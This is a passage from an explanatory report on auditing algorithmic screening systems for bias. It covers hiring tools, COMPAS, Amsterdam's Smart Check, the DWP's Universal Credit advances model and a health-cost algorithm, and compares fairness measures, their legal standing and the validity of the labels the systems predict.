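The same data revealed a harm that comparisons between groups cannot detect. If many employers use one vendor, all of them may reject the same person. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10%, or about 3,600, were recommended for none. If each model had rejected about 42% of people independently of the others, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, which would be extremely rare if the decisions were independent,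 but that is only about 20 people.

Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a second application in that period was largely judged on the same results. It also used 42 models for more than one employer, and anyone who failed one of these models at one company would fail it at the next.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the economists had deliberately made their applicants equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers would agree about some of them even without using pymetrics. Bommasani's team had no measure of ability, so they cannot say how much of the excess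 comes from sharing a vendor.

They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52, so the software had not shut anyone out completely. But when the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of jobs, a person had to apply for about 25 to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

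Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people from work. Suppose three candidates compete for two jobs at different firms. If both firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different rankings, one person is still left without a job. When the number of jobs is fixed, the choice of algorithms changes who is left out but not how many. Hedden and Raghavan add that getting past a screen is worth little to someone who isn't hired.

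This is a good answer to the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but it does not settle how long the same people stay out of work, and long unemployment particularly damages health and finances. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find when everyone uses one algorithm. The pymetrics data support this, since researchers could examine 156 employers at once using a single vendor's records.

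### Shortlists in Barcelona

Pymetrics's models scored every applicant, so the researchers could attribute the recommendations to the software. In many organisations, people and software handle different steps, and a disparity may enter at any of them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits such a system at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell leads Eticas, the auditing firm whose method she used. The audit, part of an EU-funded research project, covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

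The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters, then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns matching profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

Overall, men and women were hired at similar rates. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. This figure is uncertain because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions after it hands over a shortlist.

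Shortlisting rates within types of job were less even:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salary €15,000–24,000** | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| **Salary above €24,000** | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| **Full-time** | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| **Part-time** | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

The ratio was 1.01 in jobs paying less than €15,000, so women were at a disadvantage mainly in better-paid and full-time jobs. They also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and 15 of 20 sectors had a gap in the same direction.

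The gap between women and men also varied with age. It was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a ratio of about 0.77. The ratio was 0.94 for the youngest group, 0.87 for those aged 26 to 35 and 0.93 for those aged 36 to 45, so the gap did not grow steadily with age. People aged 55 and over were missing from the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The audit could not determine whether the service had failed to register them, search practices or employers' requirements had excluded them, or someone had removed them when preparing the dataset.

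Galdón-Clavell treats some other gaps as only indicative. Candidates from other EU countries reached the shortlist at 0.57 times the rate for Spanish candidates, but 14.5% of records had no country of origin. The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.30, based on 285 entries, about ten of which led to a shortlist. I would also be cautious about the larger groups.

The significance tests assume that every entry is independent, but the same candidate can appear in many entries, so the results are less certain than the tests indicate.

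The audit cannot show whether the software caused these gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, and the vendor did not disclose how the software matches and ranks profiles. The data also left out qualifications and work experience, and a quarter of records lacked gender. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap because analysts, not candidates, choose the matches. But analysts may have been responding to the hours or experience that candidates listed, and she accepts elsewhere that candidates' characteristics may have played a part.

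### The legal test and the question of cause

Watkins and Chen object mainly that computer scientists have mistaken the four-fifths rule for the law. Popular fairness toolkits calculate the ratio and label it "disparate impact", the name of an entire legal doctrine. Under that doctrine, a person suing a US employer must first show a disparity and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if this defense succeeds, the employer loses if a less discriminatory alternative would have met its needs.

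The ratio matters only at the first step, and even there it is not decisive. Courts generally give more weight to significance tests, and they have found against employers whose ratios were above 0.8 and in favour of employers whose ratios were below it. They also argue about whom to compare. If a fire service in Brooklyn hires few women, the right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and Watkins and Chen stress that no formula can determine which. US fair lending rules do not mention the four-fifths rule.

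A vendor should not advertise a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 as proof of compliance, and a critic should not call a ratio of 0.75 proof of illegality.

The rule's official standing is also weakening. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, according to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Courthouse News Service, 2026). The office wants plaintiffs to meet a stricter standard of causation and employers to have an easier defence. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, and the National Law Review reported in July that the agency expected to act in November, with effect from January 2027. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission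 would not repeal the Civil Rights Act, which contains the business-necessity test. But an auditor who has cited the guidelines as the standard may need to cite something else, such as a state law or the deployer's own policy.

Under any legal regime, a low ratio can result from a biased model, real differences in qualifications or who chose to apply. The 1978 guidelines recognise that recruitment affects the figures. An employer that actively recruits Black applicants may draw in more people who do not meet the requirements, which lowers its ratio. An employer with a reputation for racism may attract only the most determined and best-qualified Black candidates, and its ratio may look excellent.

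A disparity is still useful to an auditor before anyone knows its cause, though, because it shows where to look. At pymetrics, about a quarter of the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants accounted for 80% of the affected applications. An auditor could start with those 20 or so models and check which game results lowered the scores, whether the current employees used as examples were nearly all white, and whether another model would have predicted equally well with a smaller gap. In Barcelona, an auditor could start with the shortlisting of women for full-time jobs by having analysts record their searches.

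## Comparing mistakes between groups

A selection rate shows how often a system picks members of a group, but not how often it is wrong about them. To compare mistakes, an auditor has to find out which decisions were right and then choose a measure. The choice matters because reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

### Four measures of unequal error

The invented benefits agency can illustrate this with a little more detail. Its model flagged 150 of 1,000 claims, 90 of them wrongly. Suppose the claims divide as follows:

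| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | 360 | 640 |
| **Really incorrect** | 60 | 40 |
| **Flagged and incorrect** | 40 | 20 |
| **Flagged but correct** | 60 | 30 |

Honest claimants would probably care most about the false positive rate, which is the share of them that the model flags. It is still 20% for the minority and 5% for everyone else.

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged claims that contain no mistake. The model wrongly flagged 40 of the 100 flagged minority claims and 20 of the 50 other flagged claims, so the rate is 40% in both groups. A caseworker who opens a flagged file is equally likely to find a mistake whoever made the claim, so the model is fair by this measure.

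The false positive share is the percentage of everyone in a group, honest or not, who are wrongly flagged, so it measures how heavily mistaken checks fall on the group as a whole. It is 16.7% for the minority (60 of 360 people) and 4.7% for the rest (30 of 640).

Calibration is a property of the scores rather than the flags. Scores are calibrated if, in every group, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the property being predicted, and likewise for other scores. Calibration resembles equal false discovery rates but does not guarantee them. Suppose a calibrated model flags everyone who scores above 0.5. If the flagged members of one group all score 0.9 and those of another all score 0.6, the false discovery rates are 10% and 40%.

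The measures also need different evidence. An agency can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share by investigating only the claims it flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, it also has to check a random sample of unflagged claims, which many organisations never do.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute in the field was a 2016 disagreement over two of these measures. It concerned COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. US courts were using such scores to set bail, and judges in nine states saw them during sentencing.

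For *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) studied Broward County, Florida. They obtained the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people whom police there had arrested during 2013 or 2014, then looked up which of them faced new charges within two years. Of the people COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend, 61% faced new charges in that time. Only 20% of its predictions of violent crime proved correct.

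COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants roughly equally often, but it more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. In ProPublica's detailed analysis, 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants had a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants.

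Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. In July 2016, three of its researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied that a given rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white reoffended. The false discovery rates, the shares who did not reoffend, were 37% and 41%, so a medium or high score was, if anything, slightly more likely to be right for a Black defendant.

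Both calculations were correct, and both used the same records. ProPublica divided the wrongly labelled defendants by everyone who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided them by everyone who received the label. The results diverged because the base rates did: 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones faced new charges. (A new charge is not the same thing as a new crime, and closer policing of Black neighbourhoods could account for part of that gap.)

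Angwin and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for criminal history, later reoffending, age and sex. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score. This rules out some simple explanations, but it does not settle the dispute. Like the simpler false positive comparison, the regression compares people with the same later outcome, and Northpointe objected to judging the software that way at all.

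### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the pattern with one equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). It can be derived by counting the people in a group of N defendants:

- p is the base rate, so pN of them will reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of those reoffenders whom the system misses. It therefore flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them correctly.
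- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really will reoffend. It equals one minus the false discovery rate. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, so the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
- FPR is the false positive rate, which divides the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend.

N cancels out, leaving

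FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5. The system correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and, because its PPV is 0.6, wrongly flags 233 of the other 500 people, or 47%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The system correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700 people, or 20%. The false positive rate is more than twice as high in the first group, although in both groups a flag is equally reliable and the system misses the same share of reoffenders.

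With the Broward County base rates, PPVs and FNRs above, the equation gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, within about a point of what ProPublica counted. Such a gap can appear even if nobody treated the groups differently. That does not make the gap harmless or show that COMPAS was the best tool available.

A developer can equalise any two of the three quantities by letting the third differ between the groups. In the example, the false positive rate in the first group could fall to 20% while the PPV stayed at 0.6, but only if the system missed 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%.

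The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate, or if the system makes no false positive mistakes, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. It also disappears if the system flags nobody, but such a system is useless. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three conditions were calibration in each group, the same average score for people in both groups who will reoffend, and the same average score for those who will not. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

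The conflict grows as the base rates move further apart. If the base rates were 0.31 and 0.30 instead of 0.5 and 0.3, the false positive rates in the example would be 21% and 20%, a gap few people would call discrimination. An organisation that blames the mathematics for a large gap should therefore be able to show a large difference in base rates.

### Amsterdam builds Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to choose a fairness measure in advance and build a system that met it. When residents applied for welfare, a caseworker looked for irregularities and sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city found nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check,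 a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to use it to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of their applications.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, identifies two weaknesses in these data. More than half of the examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise.

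Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affected a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The city consulted widely. Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

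The city chose the false positive share as its test of fairness. Officials reasoned that a mistaken investigation harms the person investigated, so the burden should fall evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

That is a sensible reason for looking at false positives, but the false positive share is flawed because its denominator, unlike that of the false positive rate, includes people whose applications do need investigating. If a group has a higher proportion of these people, the same share of mistaken checks falls on fewer honest members. For example, if the base rates in two groups are 47% and 60%, a false positive share of 14% in both would mean false positive rates of 26% and 35%.

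### The first model and its repair

Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under all four measures it considered. TP, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and true negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged** | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| **False discovery rate** | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
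| **False positive share** | FP ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| **False positive rate** | FP ÷ (TN + FP) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures and better on the false discovery rate, much as Black defendants did under COMPAS. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The non-Dutch figure was 29% higher than the Dutch one on the measure the city had chosen, and 70% higher on the false positive rate.

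The four rates together imply base rates of 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The same figures in the earlier example were therefore close to the city's actual situation. But these base rates are far above what caseworkers found in ordinary work, so the percentages in the table do not represent the risk that a typical applicant faced.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. The results arrived in May 2022. By the city's own measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

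The city then took the unusual step of measuring its caseworkers in the same way. They erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, officials would have judged the model as if the caseworkers were unbiased.

The data scientists reweighted the training data to repair the model. Training normally gives every example equal influence. The team gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other two combinations. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and being labelled worth investigating, so facts that stood in for nationality became less useful for predicting the label.

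On the old applications, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not compared. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

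Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling the first of these side effects mathematically guaranteed. Chouldechova's equation shows that certain measures cannot all be equal when base rates differ, but not that every improvement on one makes another worse. If a data-entry error makes a model flag many honest migrants, fixing it could narrow several gaps at once. Amsterdam's trade-off was real, but its size could only be found by measuring it.

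Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, worse off. An auditor can check some of these combinations, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people in the group, and the estimates soon become too uncertain to use.

### The live pilot

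In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the applications that needed it.

More than half of the training examples were worth investigating, so the model probably greatly overestimated how common problems were among ordinary applicants, making the threshold of 0.56 too low. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of mistaken flags, but not necessarily changed who received them. Nobody has established why the bias reversed.

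The gap may be partly due to chance. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants. A 22% gap would then mean that 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, giving a z-score of about 1.3, well below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of applicants, the z-score would be 2.0. The pilot therefore gave good reason to doubt that the repair had worked, but weaker evidence of a lasting bias against women.

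Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test the model for about another 12 months, although he accepted that the city could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, decided against further testing. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Stopping the model protected people from its mistakes, but the city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had already measured and had not tried to correct.

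Sources differ on when the pilot ran and when it ended. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register of algorithms, dates the pilot to April to July 2023 and gives September 2023 as the end date. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis puts the pilot between June and August. That analysis and the Pulitzer Center's account both say the city announced in late November 2023 that it had decided to stop.

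Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* is the exception. It dates the shelving to the fall of 2024, "nearly a year" after the reporting began. But the reporters sent their first request to the city in January 2023, so nearly a year later would be late 2023. The 2024 date looks like a mistake, and November 2023 is the best date for the decision.

### Testing data that reporters could not see

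Amsterdam gave the reporters code, documents and several versions of the model soon after they asked. European data protection law prevented it from handing over individual applicants' records. Nobody outside the city could check who had been wrongly flagged without those records, so the reporters wrote the tests and sent them to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

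The city supplied these totals as tables of correct and mistaken flags, like the one for the invented agency, for the model before and after reweighting. The tables covered eight ways of dividing applicants, by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, and three datasets: the training and test data, the 2021–22 applications and the pilot. With the four counts for each group, the reporters could calculate any measure in this section, including ones the city had not chosen, and they found the problem with parents this way.

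The arrangement depended on trust, since officials could have altered the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that they had, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the findings were the same in substance. The method is still promising for public bodies that hold sensitive records, particularly if they save the exact data and code behind each published result.

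### Britain's Universal Credit advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measures fairness differently. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. A machine-learning model scores these requests and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. DWP has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

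DWP published its first detailed fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares groups on how often the model refers their requests and on the PPV, the share of those referrals that are correct. A referral counts as correct if the employee declines the advance, though a refusal does not prove fraud. Each number below is a group's figure divided by the figure for the largest comparison group, and DWP treats ratios outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

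| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16–24** | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| **Aged 25–34** | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| **Aged 45–54** | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| **Aged 55–65** | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| **Non-UK nationals** | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| **Couples** | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| **Reported an illness** | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

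The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49.24 for referrals and 0.23 for correct referrals. People of that age can rarely claim Universal Credit, so they made up only 0.1% of the data, and the exact figures therefore mean little.

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are harder to dismiss. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct only slightly more than half as often. The older group's false positive share, the measure Amsterdam used, must therefore have been more than 2.8 times the younger group's. DWP acknowledged that for these ages the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

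The result for nationality resembles the COMPAS dispute. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be correct, so the model was fair by Northpointe's standard. But it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so if fraud is rare in both groups, its false positive rate for them was also about 2.3 times as high.

DWP counts a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, since a group with more fraud should attract more referrals. A bad result can pass this test. Couples were slightly less likely than single claimants to be referred, and their referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. If 20% of single claimants' referrals were correct, fewer than 5% of couples' would be. DWP still called the ratios consistent because both were below 1. The result for people who reported an illness also passed, although their referrals were correct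 only about half as often as other people's. The model did at least refer far fewer of them.

The assessment gives only ratios, not false positive or false discovery rates. It reports that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection. The upper end of DWP's estimate for fraud and error is £60 million of the £800 million advanced, or 7.5%. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of referrals would be correct and 78% mistaken. This is rough, because the estimate counts money rather than requests and includes honest errors. But DWP already sends a random sample of low-risk requests to its staff, so it may be able to estimate the false positive rate for at least the larger groups.

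### DWP's case and its critics

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, which it promised to retrain. Its main argument is that a person always makes the decision, without seeing the risk score or being told that the model made the referral. Staff also receive randomly chosen requests, so they cannot assume that every file is suspicious. DWP argues that the alternative is to demand evidence from everyone. Approved referrals delay payment by a median of one day, and people whose requests are declined can apply again.

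These are substantial safeguards, and a mistaken referral here is usually far less serious than an Amsterdam home visit. However, the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and people who request an advance need money immediately. Human review also cannot remove the disparity in referrals, because it begins after the model's referral.

The assessment covers only one protected characteristic, age. Fewer than 70% of the referred claimants had given usable answers to the optional questions about race and other traits, so DWP did not analyse those traits. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP was right to worry about who answers optional questions, but its caution leaves any effect on racial groups unknown rather than ruled out.

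Campaigners had sought this information for years. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, obtained by the legal charity Public Law Project through a freedom of information request, that had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained disparities. The group's description of the model as "riddled with" bias is too sweeping, since unequal referral rates alone do not establish bias. Its demand for an explanation is much better justified, especially for the older claimants, whom the model refers more often and less accurately.

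The model's benefits also look modest. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that this raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud, but that does not show that this model's benefits justify its unequal burden on different groups.

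The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, investigated claims that the model discriminated by nationality and closed the case in August 2026 without further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). After a site visit and a review of classified material, it was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and that DWP had effective safeguards. The first finding is good evidence against the crudest form of disparate treatment, using nationality itself as a risk factor. But it does not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, since other facts can act as proxies for nationality.

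DWP was still using the model in April 2026. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated July and published in September, is about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The disparities need a separate check, because retraining could make the model better at finding fraud without making its mistakes more equal between groups.

In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The reply may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to an employee first, but it did not answer the MP's question about unequal treatment. DWP is also testing another model to choose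 existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department again says that staff will make all the decisions.

### Which parts of the choice are ethical

Choosing between these measures partly means deciding whose complaint matters most, and more data cannot settle that question. An honest applicant who faces a higher risk of investigation than other honest applicants has a complaint about false positive rates. A defendant whose high score is weaker evidence against him than it would be against someone else has a complaint about false discovery rates or calibration.

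Data cannot determine how many mistakes a system must catch to justify investigating one honest person, how large a gap between groups is tolerable, or whether a government should score welfare applicants at all. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, complained that the city's many technical protocols had obscured such questions, which she considered political and ethical. The council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

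Other parts of the choice are empirical. An auditor can measure base rates if somebody checks a random sample, and can investigate whether a difference between groups is real or reflects whom officials used to check. The findings can change the ethical argument. If past investigators checked migrants more closely and so recorded more of their mistakes, equal false discovery rates measured against those records would be poor evidence of fairness. An auditor can also find out how being flagged affects people, whether another model has smaller gaps at a similar cost, and whether a repair still works on new applicants.

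For a system that chooses people to investigate, the false positive rate is usually the best measure to start with, because the system's false positives harm honest people. The false discovery rate should appear beside it, since it measures the share of investigations that are wasted. The case for starting with the false positive rate is less clear for COMPAS, because a judge who reads a score has good reason to want it to mean the same thing for every defendant. Whichever measure an organisation prefers, it should publish the four counts for each group, so that people who disagree with its choice can calculate other measures.

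## Checking whether a system predicts the right thing

False positive rates, calibration and other measures of error compare a system's output with recorded outcomes, which are taken as true. A system can do well on all these measures and still serve its purpose badly, so an auditor also has to check validity, meaning whether the scores reflect what the organisation cares about in the setting where it uses them. Validity depends partly on the choice of label and partly on whether the system is as accurate in use as it was on the developers' old data.

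Suppose caseworkers at the invented benefits agency had marked a claim "incorrect" whenever it lacked a document. The model would learn to predict missing documents. An auditor who checked the model's flags against the caseworkers' records might conclude that most flags were right, even though many of the flagged families had claimed exactly what they were due.

Comparing groups may not reveal that a system predicts the wrong thing. If the label is equally poor for everybody, the system fails every group to the same extent and the ratios between groups are close to 1. If the label is worse for one group, the records that the auditor uses to check the predictions are already biased.

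### Health costs as a stand-in for need

US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. The researchers had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which is unusual for outsiders. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

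The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers compared patients who had the same score and found that Black patients were, on average, sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

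The score was fair as a prediction of cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how much care Black patients needed. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination by doctors and distrust of them.

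An auditor using only the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, would have suspected discrimination against the wrong group here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected, so the impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63. The disadvantage to Black patients appears only after allowing for how ill people were.

To measure the size of the bias, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

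### What a different label changed

That last figure, 46.5%, comes from a simulation that involved no new label. It moved patients around using illnesses that no model could have known in advance, because they came from the year the algorithm was trying to predict. People often misread the figure. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) aptly describes the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", but presents 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a better label.

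Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| **Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays)** | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
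| **Active chronic conditions** | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for more of the chronic illness among the hospital's patients and less of the hospital's spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money could defend predicting cost, and the researchers accept that cost was a reasonable choice given the programme's aims. But the hospital should then describe the programme as a way to control costs, because its patients and doctors would otherwise assume that the sickest people come first.

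Doctors, who made the final enrollment decisions, corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the new label was still an experiment, and the researchers hoped the manufacturer would build it into the product.

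### A score of 0.94 that missed one child in four

Cost had some connection with need, but developers may also choose a label because it is easy to predict. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes such a case in a national child-welfare system in Latin America, which Eticas examined in 2019 and 2020. The paper does not name the country, and the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, so outsiders cannot check the account.

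The model combines 280 variables from seven administrative sources and scores 3.9 million children. Every month it helps produce priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, suggesting an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores. Staff are supposed to read the score as the risk that somebody is violating a child's rights. But the model predicts whether the child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. The developers had chosen, from five candidate labels, the one that the model could predict best.

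Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore picks out children who resemble the agency's past cases and is likely to give low scores to those the agency has always overlooked.

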